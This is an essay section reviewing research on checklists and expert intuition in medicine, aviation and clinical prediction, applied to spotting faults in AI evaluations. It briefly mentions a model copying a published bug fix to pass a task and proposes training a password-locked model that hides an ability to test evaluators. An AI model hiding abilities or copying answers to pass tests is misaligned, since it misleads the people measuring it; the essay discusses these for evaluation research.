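Ninety medical students in Berlin, in the fourth year of a six-year course, each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient they could order any of 30 tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third group did the same using a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the correct diagnosis for only three of the six patients. Kämmer and colleagues swapped which three these were between students,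 and warned everyone that the answer might not be on the list.

| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Wrote down the correct diagnosis at some point | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 49% | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Instruction and a list with the answer | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
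| Instruction and a list without the answer | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The list greatly improved accuracy when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than with no list, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The effect on confidence was clearer. After adjustment for case difficulty and whether the student's diagnosis was correct, lists with and without the correct diagnosis both raised confidence by about 10 points over the control group. Students therefore couldn't tell from their added confidence whether the list contained the correct diagnosis.

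Students whose list left out the correct diagnosis thought of it almost as often as those who had only the instruction (66% and 69%), but they settled on it less often (43% and 53%). If that gap is real, the printed alternatives led some students to reject a correct diagnosis they had thought of. When the list included the correct diagnosis, a quarter of the final diagnoses were still wrong.

Kämmer and colleagues conclude that the possible harm from incomplete lists calls their overall benefit into question, because no list can contain every relevant diagnosis. Their own figures allow a more favourable reading. Suppose that a list contains the answer in a share *c* of cases. Expected accuracy is then

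75*c* + 43(1 − *c*) percent,

which is higher than the control group's 49% once *c* exceeds about 19%. Compared with the students who only had the instruction, the threshold is about 31%. So a list with many gaps can still raise average accuracy. For a disease that isn't on it, however, *c* is zero, and the best estimate is a small loss.

All of this evidence comes from students and fairly typical cases. Experienced doctors might rely less on the list or notice more quickly that nothing on it fits.

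General advice did little to improve diagnosis. In the Berlin study, instructing participants to consider and rank alternatives raised accuracy by only four points, which wasn't significant. For *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017) taught medical students in Malaysia a four-part checklist that included the question "What else could it be?" Two weeks later, their median score on a test of clinical judgment was 18.65 out of 30, compared with 18.15 for students without the checklist. The checklist group did better in the first half of the test but not in the second. Chew and colleagues think these students ran short of time and dropped the checklist, and some of the students' comments support this. However, the researchers seem to have split the test in half only after finding no overall difference.

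### Checking a heart tracing twice

Another kind of checklist covers where the doctor should look but not what they might find there. Several experiments have tested such checklists on electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity.

In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013), 15 heart specialists in training, with 8 to 11 years of experience reading ECGs, interpreted 12 difficult tracings and then checked their work. For six tracings they looked again without a list and corrected a net 3 of 148 errors. For the other six they used a list of features to review, including the heart rate, the rhythm and the intervals between waves, and corrected 26 of 134 errors, or about 19%. Checking took 63 seconds with the list and 35 without.

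A weakness of this comparison is that everyone checked one set of tracings without the list and then a different set with it. A later paper, *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), fixed this by choosing at random which tracings each reader checked with the list. Its 16 readers were less experienced than those in the earlier study. Out of about 1.5 errors per ECG, they corrected 0.27 with the list and 0.04 without it. Eye tracking showed that with the list, they spent longer on each tracing, looked at more of it, and made more small eye movements within each part. The extra time may explain some of the benefit, since the experiment didn't hold it constant.

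A diagnostic checklist seems to help only if doctors can go back to the evidence. In an experiment with a heart simulator, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013) found that a checklist improved diagnoses when doctors could collect more information, but not when they went through the items from memory.

Timing may matter too. In the experiments above, readers formed their own opinion before they saw the list. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, instead gave 61 doctors a checklist to use during their first reading of each ECG. One version warned of cognitive biases and another prompted them to recall medical knowledge. Neither was significantly better than no list, even though the researchers had designed half of the ECGs to mislead.

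### How far a list closes the gap with experts

One of the ECG experiments provides direct evidence on whether a checklist can replace expertise. In *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014), 44 people at three levels of experience read ten ECGs and then checked them with a six-item list.

| Readers | Errors on ten ECGs | Corrected with the list | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
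| 16 novices | 32.4 | 2.6 (8%) | 29.8 |
| 20 intermediates | 30.5 | 1.6 (5%) | 28.9 |
| 8 experts | 16.5 | 0.5 (3%) | 16.0 |

Novices corrected the most errors with the checklist, though the differences in improvement between the groups could be due to chance. They started with about 16 more errors than the experts, and the checklist removed fewer than three. Novices with the checklist still made nearly twice as many errors as experts without it.

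In August 2026, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues published *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, which found no benefit from a checklist for reading children's ECGs. They randomly assigned 31 paediatricians in the Balearic Islands to read ten ECGs with or without a ten-item list that gave exact thresholds for abnormal findings and named the diseases each might indicate. Doctors with the list recognized signs of a risk of sudden death 72.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for those without it. The difference wasn't significant, and the study was too small to detect an effect of less than about 15 percentage points. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the reader lacks the specialist knowledge to apply it.

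Reviews of the wider research give only modest support for checklists and similar aids. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of these aids and found small improvements in accuracy. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) looked only at studies in real clinical settings and found limited evidence that doctors were using such methods in practice. Some of the more promising results came from computer alerts and from having a second person or team review the patient.

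### What carries over to AI evaluation

Before a run, evaluators can use a checklist much as surgeons do. Someone already knows the token limit and the software versions, and can check that a known solution passes. If teamwork explains part of the benefit in surgery, the people who wrote the tasks and the people who built the scaffold should go through the list together. That conversation might reveal problems like the conflicting instructions on AssistantBench.

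The ECG experiments suggest reading a transcript and forming an opinion first, then returning to the transcript with a short list of places to check, such as the limits, the tool errors and the point where the answer first appears. Filling in the list from memory would probably achieve little.

Every ECG has a rate, a rhythm and intervals, but transcripts of a hacking puzzle and a flight booking have much less in common. Sibbald and colleagues say their kind of checklist is poorly suited to problems whose key features are hard to predict, such as general fatigue. For these they point to a different method, in which doctors ask what else should be present if their diagnosis is correct. An evaluator facing an unexplained low score has the same kind of problem and can use the same method, for example by checking whether weaker models pass a task that a stronger one failed.

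The Berlin experiment also suggests that an evaluator who checks a result against a list of known faults and finds none may become more confident in it, even when it has a fault that isn't on the list. Scores alone won't show this risk. Automated scanners may have the same effect on people who read their output. Kämmer and colleagues cite a study in which computer readings of ECGs improved doctors' interpretations when the readings were correct and may have made them less accurate when the readings were wrong.

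The fields differ most in what happens after a mistake. Abimanyi-Ochom and colleagues use a definition of diagnostic error that depends on "the eventual appreciation of more definitive information", such as when a patient gets worse or a later test reveals the disease. Surgeons can count deaths within 30 days whether or not anyone filled in the checklist properly, and Urbach and colleagues could therefore question the claims made for the checklist.

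A missed fault in an AI evaluation usually has no such consequence. It produces a plausible score, so nobody has a reason to look again. The grading errors on CORE-Bench were discovered only when a model became good enough for them to matter and a researcher read its rejected answers. Because researchers don't know how often they miss faults, they can't test an evaluation checklist by comparing that rate before and after introducing it. They can test it with planted faults, but only ones that somebody has already thought of.

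In one American emergency department, a radiologist reread every X-ray within 12 hours and the staff discussed common errors each month. Error rates fell significantly. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is a second audit by an independent team, as happened by accident with τ-bench.

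## What does aviation show about checklists and unfamiliar failures?

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from pilots. In October 1935 the prototype of Boeing's Model 299 bomber crashed just after take-off at an Army airfield in Ohio, killing two of the men on board. The experienced test crew had forgotten to release a lock that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. They knew how to release it, so more training might not have helped. Army pilots instead wrote short lists of things to check at each stage of a flight.

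Pilots use two kinds of checklist. Normal checklists belong to stages of every flight, such as the descent or the landing, so the crew always knows which one comes next. Emergency checklists help with malfunctions, and the crew first has to recognize the problem well enough to choose the right one. Confirming the token limit before an evaluation run is like working through a normal checklist, but an evaluator looking at an unexplained score of zero is more like a crew that still has to work out which emergency checklist to use.

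### Sixty ordinary flights

For half a century, human-performance specialists paid little attention to how pilots used normal checklists. That changed after two accidents, including one in 1987 in which a Northwest Airlines jet took off without its flaps set. According to AIN (2023), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked for research into whether some ways of presenting a checklist work better than others, and NASA undertook it.

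*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) found crews running several items together, leaving checklists unfinished after an interruption, and seeing a wrongly set switch as correctly set. Many airlines redesigned their checklists in response. But the study was qualitative, so it couldn't measure how common these lapses were.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, counted them. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 normal flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. There were 899. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, such as a missed altitude call, and 314 were in operating the aircraft. The other 194 involved checklists:

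| What the pilot did | Times |
| --- | --- |
| Used the checklist in place of the work it was meant to check | 48 |
| Answered without looking, answered before looking, or called an item correct when it wasn't | 43 |
| Omitted, merged or misworded items, or didn't announce that the list was complete | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Forgot to call for the checklist | 13 |

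A pilot normally sets the controls from memory in a fixed sequence, called a flow, and then runs a shorter checklist covering the most critical items. At one airline, the flow during descent includes scanning the flight instruments for signs of failure, but the checklist doesn't. The checklist was written to confirm steps already taken, so a pilot who skips the flow and uses only the checklist never makes that scan. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake by ticking off known faults instead of reading transcripts.

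Crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, a small share of the items on their checklists. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, which makes the rate about 1.6 deviations per hundred. Dismukes and Berman put it well under 1%, because a pilot can get each item wrong in several ways. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard.

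More worryingly, crews corrected only 14% of the checklist deviations and 18% of all deviations. Rank seems to have mattered. Captains who were monitoring pointed out 28% of the first officer's deviations, but first officers who were monitoring pointed out only 12% of the captain's. Either the first officers noticed less or they were more reluctant to speak up, and we can't tell which from the data. Similarly, having a second person read a transcript may be less of a safeguard than it seems if the first reader is that person's boss.

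One observer made all of these counts, and nobody could check his reliability. He was also taking notes when the crews were busiest, so he probably missed some deviations.

Such lapses can contribute to accidents. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators had attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch the omission. These figures don't show how often checklists fail, because they leave out flights on which a checklist caught the error and no accident followed. On one of the 60 observed flights, for example, a captain forgot to set his navigation radio and the approach checklist caught it.

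### Saying "set" without checking

A pilot who answers a checklist item without looking usually believes his answer. He may have set the switch a minute earlier and be answering from memory. But he has also set it on hundreds of previous flights, perhaps including one that morning, and can confuse those memories with the current flight.

A pilot can also look at a switch without noticing its actual position. The switch has been in the right position nearly every time, so a pilot who glances at it can "see" it there even when it isn't. Berman could judge only which way a pilot's head was turned, so these cases are hard to distinguish from not looking at all. Eye-tracking studies at NASA give some independent support. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, a pilot describes how crews in these studies sometimes looked at an instrument and saw what they expected instead of what was there. With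 enough repetition, a pilot may also start giving the spoken answer automatically, before checking anything.

Vague checklist items make it easier to miss a fault. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances over an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at the landing altitude selector and answers "Set", but a fault could be in another control on the same panel.

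In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurization system switched to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The crew missed this during their preflight procedures, the Before Start checklist, and the After Takeoff checklist. When a warning came on during the climb, they apparently mistook it for one about the aircraft's take-off configuration. They kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

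Dismukes and Berman recommend that checklists avoid items covering several controls and specify a response for each control. The standard answer for the landing gear is "down, three green", which directs the pilot to three particular lights. Similarly, an evaluator who must write "token limit: 2 million" has to do more than one who can write "token limit: OK". But even a specific answer can become automatic, because the lights are green on almost every flight.

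### The same emergency, rehearsed and unrehearsed

The Helios crew's last mistake was to misidentify a problem they had noticed, so the right emergency checklist didn't help them.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment published in 2013 by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies took the form they knew from training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies happened in circumstances that differed from the usual drills. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists the emergencies as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and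 reports that pilots responded more slowly when they weren't expecting them.

The pilots knew the responses, since they had produced them in the rehearsed version. They seem to have lacked practice in identifying the problem from the evidence. A drill doesn't provide that practice if everyone knows which emergency is coming and when. Geven thinks people need to learn these recognition skills.

Another possible explanation is that the pilots recognized the problem but responded badly because they were startled. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. In their own experiment, 20 airline pilots practised recovering from several stalls, with feedback from an instructor. They then faced one more stall twice, once announced and once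 disguised, and half the pilots got the disguised version first. In this stall, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

The pilots followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall was a surprise, although they had practised it in the same session, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. But to disguise the stall, the researchers had asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which took their eyes off the instruments just as the stall began. Distraction may therefore explain some of the difference, so even this cleaner experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in recognizing the stall.

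Real flights give stronger evidence that crews can fail to select the right checklist. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 failed to recognize that their airspeed readings had become unreliable, and then that the aircraft had stalled. Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, note that 13 other crews, from five airlines, had previously encountered similar airspeed faults. At least nine of those crews misdiagnosed the fault or didn't diagnose it, and none appeared to use the correct procedure. A written procedure existed, but it was very hard to tell from the cockpit that it applied.

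Clewley and Nixon suggest that pilots recognize typical examples of an emergency much more easily than unusual ones, just as most people think of a robin as a bird sooner than they do a penguin. They asked pilots at one European airline to rate, from 1 to 9, how typical three kinds of unsafe landing approach were. Flying too fast scored 5.8, descending too quickly 4.9, and having the engines at idle 4.7. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines jet hit the sea wall at San Francisco after an approach with idle engines and a high rate of descent. Its crew had more than 26,000 hours of experience between them. The crash fits the theory, but the survey measured how typical the events seemed to pilots, not whether pilots would recognize them.

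If varied experience builds recognition, test pilots should do better than airline pilots, since they deliberately fly aircraft in unusual states. In a small study reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Test pilots are also highly selected, so their varied experience may not fully explain the difference.

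### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 climbing out of LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Recognizing the problem was comparatively easy this time. Sullenberger called for the checklist for the failure of both engines, and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, started on it while Sullenberger flew. The NTSB judged it the most applicable checklist in the handbook. But it was designed for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try restarting the engines on the way down. Skiles got through about a third of it. He lost time trying to restart engines that investigators later found were too damaged to restart, and the crew never reached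 the instructions for landing on water.

Within seconds of the bird strike, before asking for the checklist, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. The checklist included this step, but the crew wouldn't have reached it in time. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit early improved the outcome by keeping the electrical power on and preserving the flight computer's protection against a stall. Sullenberger also had to choose where to land. He chose the river, which the NTSB agreed offered the best chance of survival.

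The expert used the checklist and assigned a colleague to follow it, although people sometimes tell the story as if he knew better than the checklist. The right list for the problem was written on an assumption about height that didn't hold. The same thing can happen with a list of evaluation faults. "Missing package: install it and rerun" is good advice on most benchmarks but not on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests installation. An evaluator has to recognize the fault and also know what assumptions the entry depends on.

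One good outcome also doesn't show that pilots should generally trust their instincts over a procedure. Four weeks later, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls, when the standard recovery is to push the nose down. Everyone on board died. Diarra and colleagues cite the captain's response as an instinctive reaction to being startled.

### Lists that accidents have corrected

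After Flight 1549, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. Aviation checklists often improve this way, after an accident exposes a gap and investigators with legal powers and flight recorders establish what happened. Ordinary flights can expose gaps too. In Dismukes and Berman's study, crews at one airline had to suspend an approach checklist halfway through, and the airline corrected it before the study ended.

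Fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 per million in recent years, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*. Checklists can't account for the whole decline, because engines, navigation and training also changed over the same period.

Even with this much feedback, the checklists have gaps. Burian, Dismukes and Barshi (*The Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project*, 2003) observe that emergency procedures can be confusing and tend to deal with the faulty system instead of the whole situation. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, 2022) argue that advanced aircraft can now be in so many states that no set of "if this, then that" checklists will cover them all.

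Learning from failures is harder in AI evaluation than in aviation. A checklist for the A320 applies to thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so one crew's bad experience helps all the others. Benchmarks have much less in common, and models and scaffolds change every few months. Evaluators have transcripts, which are similar to flight recorders, but no obvious event like a crash prompts them to read them.

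Evaluators have it easier in other respects. They can spend a week on a suspicious result, rerun the task and ask a colleague, whereas Skiles had a few minutes. Much of pilots' trouble with surprise probably comes from having to act at once, so the simulator results may exaggerate how badly an evaluator would handle an unfamiliar fault.

Casner's experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could give evaluators transcripts containing known faults. In one condition, they would tell the evaluators which type of fault to look for. In the other, they would mix the same types of fault, unannounced, with sound transcripts from a benchmark the evaluators hadn't seen. The study of rigged backtests did roughly this with a language model, which found more of the planted flaws when the prompt named their types. Nobody appears to have tried it with human evaluators.

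## When does expert judgment deserve trust, and can it be written down?

An experienced evaluator may sense within a minute of opening a transcript that something is wrong with the run, well before being able to say what. Colleagues then have to decide whether to spend a day looking into it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explain when this kind of intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts who use it well. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

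They trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, which are signs that reliably accompany what the expert is judging. The expert must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units seem to meet both conditions. Some could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and the tests and the baby's condition then showed whether they were right. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

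Without these conditions, an expert's confidence is a poor reason to trust their judgment. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident when he assessed new candidates.

The two conditions come from comparing professions rather than from an experiment. It can also be hard to know beforehand whether an environment is regular enough. Philip Tetlock, for example, needed about 15 years to show that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

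### Which faults an evaluator can learn to recognize

Nobody has measured how accurate evaluators are on each type of fault, but the two conditions suggest where their judgment should be good:

| Suspected fault | Regular cue? | How the evaluator finds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashed environment or missing package | Usually, an error message | Repair it and rerun the task |
| Grader rejects a right answer | Yes, once someone reads the answer | Regrade the saved output |
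| Grader accepts a wrong answer | Often none | Only if someone checks the passes |
| Answer looked up during the test | Usually, in the tool outputs | Remove the source and rerun |
| Open refusal | Yes, though the wording varies | Change the prompt and rerun |
| Giving up | Weak, since inability looks the same | Change the prompt and rerun, with an unclear result if the model still stops |
| Answer remembered from training | Weak and inconsistent | Perhaps never |

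A crashed environment is close to ideal for learning to recognize spurious failures, because the evaluator can fix the suspected cause and may know within hours whether the agent can now do the task. If the agent passes after the repair, the original failure was probably spurious. Another failure is still hard to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability or the environment may have a second fault.

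Memorization is the hardest problem for evaluators to learn to recognize from experience. An evaluator may suspect it in dozens of transcripts over several years and never learn which suspicions were right, because developers seldom let outsiders search their training data.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and since he didn't wash his hands, he spread the disease himself. Evaluators run a similar risk when they drop suspect tasks and take the rise in the score as confirmation that the tasks were flawed, since dropping sound but very hard tasks would raise it too.

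Another weakness of repairing and rerunning as a way to train evaluators is that it gives feedback only on faults somebody suspected. Evaluators can learn to raise fewer false alarms, but not to notice what they have been overlooking. For that, the team needs cases where it already knows the truth. For example, it could train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then test whether evaluators without the password can find the ability.

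Because the faults differ so much, knowing that someone is an experienced evaluator doesn't settle how much to trust them. Kahneman and Klein observe that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Financial auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Success in one area can make people overconfident in the other. An evaluator's excellent record of identifying broken environments is therefore little extra reason to trust their judgment about memorization.

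Experts tend to be better at noticing that a case is odd than at knowing whether their explanation of it is correct. Kahneman and Klein think this is because experts know the patterns in the outside world that an odd case breaks, but people have little ability to inspect where their own judgments come from. An expert's claim that "something is wrong with this run" therefore deserves more trust than their claim that "the model memorized the answer", even when they sound equally sure of both.

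### The case for rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

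*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no extra information, but it gave the same evidence the same weight every time.

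Transcript reviewers are inconsistent too, so a fixed rule based on a good reviewer's habits might well outperform that reviewer on faults that are already well defined. But the clinicians and formulas in these studies only had to combine evidence that someone had already selected, such as a set of test scores. In an AI evaluation, the hard part is often discovering which evidence matters. No formula would have included the folder names in AgentHarm's error messages before someone noticed that they revealed the test.

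Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs before it can replace a person:

- confidence that it uses the right variables;
- an outcome that can be measured reliably;
- a body of similar cases;
- enough benefit to justify the cost;
- little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete.

Open refusals on a single benchmark come close to meeting these requirements, which is consistent with the near-perfect score of the refusal scanner built for Cybench. Memorization fails the second requirement because there is usually no reliable record of the outcome to fit a formula to. The last requirement is hard to meet for any fault because the models keep changing.

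### Broken legs

Meehl also described a situation in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who knows about this one should predict that he will stay home.

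Here the "formula" is the grader's verdict, and an evaluator who calls a result spurious is claiming to have seen a broken leg. Sometimes that claim is fair. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the published fix for a Django bug, anyone reading the transcript could confirm it, and the copying made the pass nearly worthless as evidence of ability. Other people can't confirm a feeling that a score is too high for a particular model, and the feeling alone doesn't discredit the score. A missing package is an intermediate case, because anyone can see the error but the agent may have found another way to do the task.

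Experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to see too many exceptions to it. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that when clinicians overruled a formula, they were wrong more often than right. They thought clinicians might do better by overruling it less often, but said that nobody had tested this adequately.

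Simple arithmetic shows how a fairly good reviewer can make the results worse. Let *b* be the share of results that are spurious, *s* the share of those that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of sound results that the reviewer overturns by mistake. The review reduces the number of errors only if

*b* × *s* > (1 − *b*) × *f*.

If 5% of 1,000 results are spurious, a reviewer who overturns 80% of the spurious results and 10% of the sound ones will correct 40 errors and introduce 95, raising the number of wrong results from 50 to 105. To reduce errors when 5% of results are spurious, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 4% of the sound ones. But if half of the results were spurious, the same reviewer would correct 400 errors and introduce 50.

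When faults are as common as they were among τ-bench's airline tasks, the answer key itself is unreliable, and it makes more sense to repair it than to keep overruling it case by case.

Evaluators can also often repair a suspected fault and run the task again, whereas Meehl's clinicians couldn't repeat a case after overruling a forecast. When evaluators can do this, they use judgment only to choose which runs to repeat, so a mistaken suspicion wastes some computing time but doesn't corrupt the score. The research on clinicians is most worrying for faults that a rerun can't settle, and memorization is again the main example.

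### What the chick sexers couldn't explain

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching so they don't spend money feeding birds that will never lay. The sexes look almost the same at that age. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, describes experts who tell them apart quickly and reliably but say that in many cases they have no idea how they do it. The skill looks like a perfect example of *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words.

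In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to put the skill of chick sexers into words. Biederman had looked at published pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost 20 years without working out how males and females differed. They visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled a bead about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead was usually rounded in males and pointed or flat in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed with the sketch.

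They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Students and staff with no experience of chick sexing judged 18 pictures, half of them of males, then judged the same pictures again in a different order. Only some received the sheet between the two rounds, and nobody was told which answers had been right.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
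| Novices who didn't | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

After reading the instructions, the novices also made mistakes on mostly the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the instructions described a cue the professionals actually use.

The test differed from the professionals' normal work, so it doesn't show that one minute of reading replaced decades of practice. The pictures showed an unusually high proportion of rare and difficult types. Professionals normally handle a live chick and can press on the bead to see its shape better, and none of them remembered having seen such pictures before. They reported being right about 99.4% of the time at work, while the instructed novices reach about 90% if the 18 pictures are weighted by how common each type is.

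The gap between 90% and 99% accuracy matters a great deal in a hatchery. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. At 90%, a sexer would have lost more than two cents per bird. The professionals said they took between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95%, and two to six years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that an album of those types, with the important features marked, would also speed this up, but they didn't test it.

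So a short text captured the main cue and left out many of the exceptions. A list of evaluation faults may well do the same. But chick sexing is unusually easy to write down, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain why. The anatomy doesn't change, and when sexers disagreed about a bird, they could cut it open and look. Evaluators have no comparably direct way to see whether a model remembered an answer, so even if they described the cue they use, nobody could easily check whether it was right.

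### What surgeons leave out

Experts leave out a lot without noticing when they write down what they do for a checklist. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports an experiment with three experts who taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a full list of steps they had drawn up with three other surgeons.

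On average, the teachers left out 14 of the 27 actions, 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. The experts also gave interviews that used *cognitive task analysis*, a method designed to draw out such knowledge. They described 20 of the operation's 46 steps without prompting and 31 with prompting, so about a third were still missing.

These figures cover three people and one operation, and a particular surgeon may have considered some of the missing steps unnecessary. Still, the high rate of missing decisions should concern anyone writing a guide to spurious results, because recognizing such results mostly involves decisions. An evaluator might write "check the tool errors" and forget to mention how they know which errors to ignore.

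Better interviews can recover some of this. The nurses in the newborn units couldn't at first say how they recognized an infection. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of cues, including some that hadn't appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues became the basis for a training course. Researchers could similarly ask AI evaluators to go back through a fault they had found, message by message, and say what they noticed and what they had expected instead.

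Some evidence suggests that novices perform better when they learn from such interviews. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons about the same operation and turned the results into a checklist and a course. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to that course or the usual one. When the participants performed the operation on a model, those who had taken the new course scored 17.75 out of 19, and the others scored 15.14.

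The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new course because its teacher was one of the surgeons the researchers had interviewed, and the examiners graded everyone with the checklist the course was based on. The operation also has a fixed sequence, and the trainees knew which operation they were performing. The result is good evidence that interviews can improve a procedure people already know they need, but we can infer little from it about recognizing an unfamiliar fault.

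### Rules that need skill to apply

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, had a more basic objection to written rules. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explains that cyclists stay upright by steering in a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of their lean and the square of their speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and someone who learns it from a book still can't ride. Polanyi argues that the rules of a skilled practice can guide only people who can fit them into practical knowledge they already have. Adding a rule about how to apply the first one doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to apply that rule too.

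The surgeons' checklist has a line of this kind, "Identify incision location". It only helps trainees who already know how to find the location, by reminding them to do it.

Polanyi's argument is sound, but people sometimes read too much into it. Applying the chick-sexing instructions also took skill, but only the ability to tell a round shape from a pointed one, which every novice already had. A checklist's intended readers likewise need to have the skill that each item requires. A competent non-expert can compare an answer key with a written policy, but may not know whether an agent should have been able to get around a tool error.

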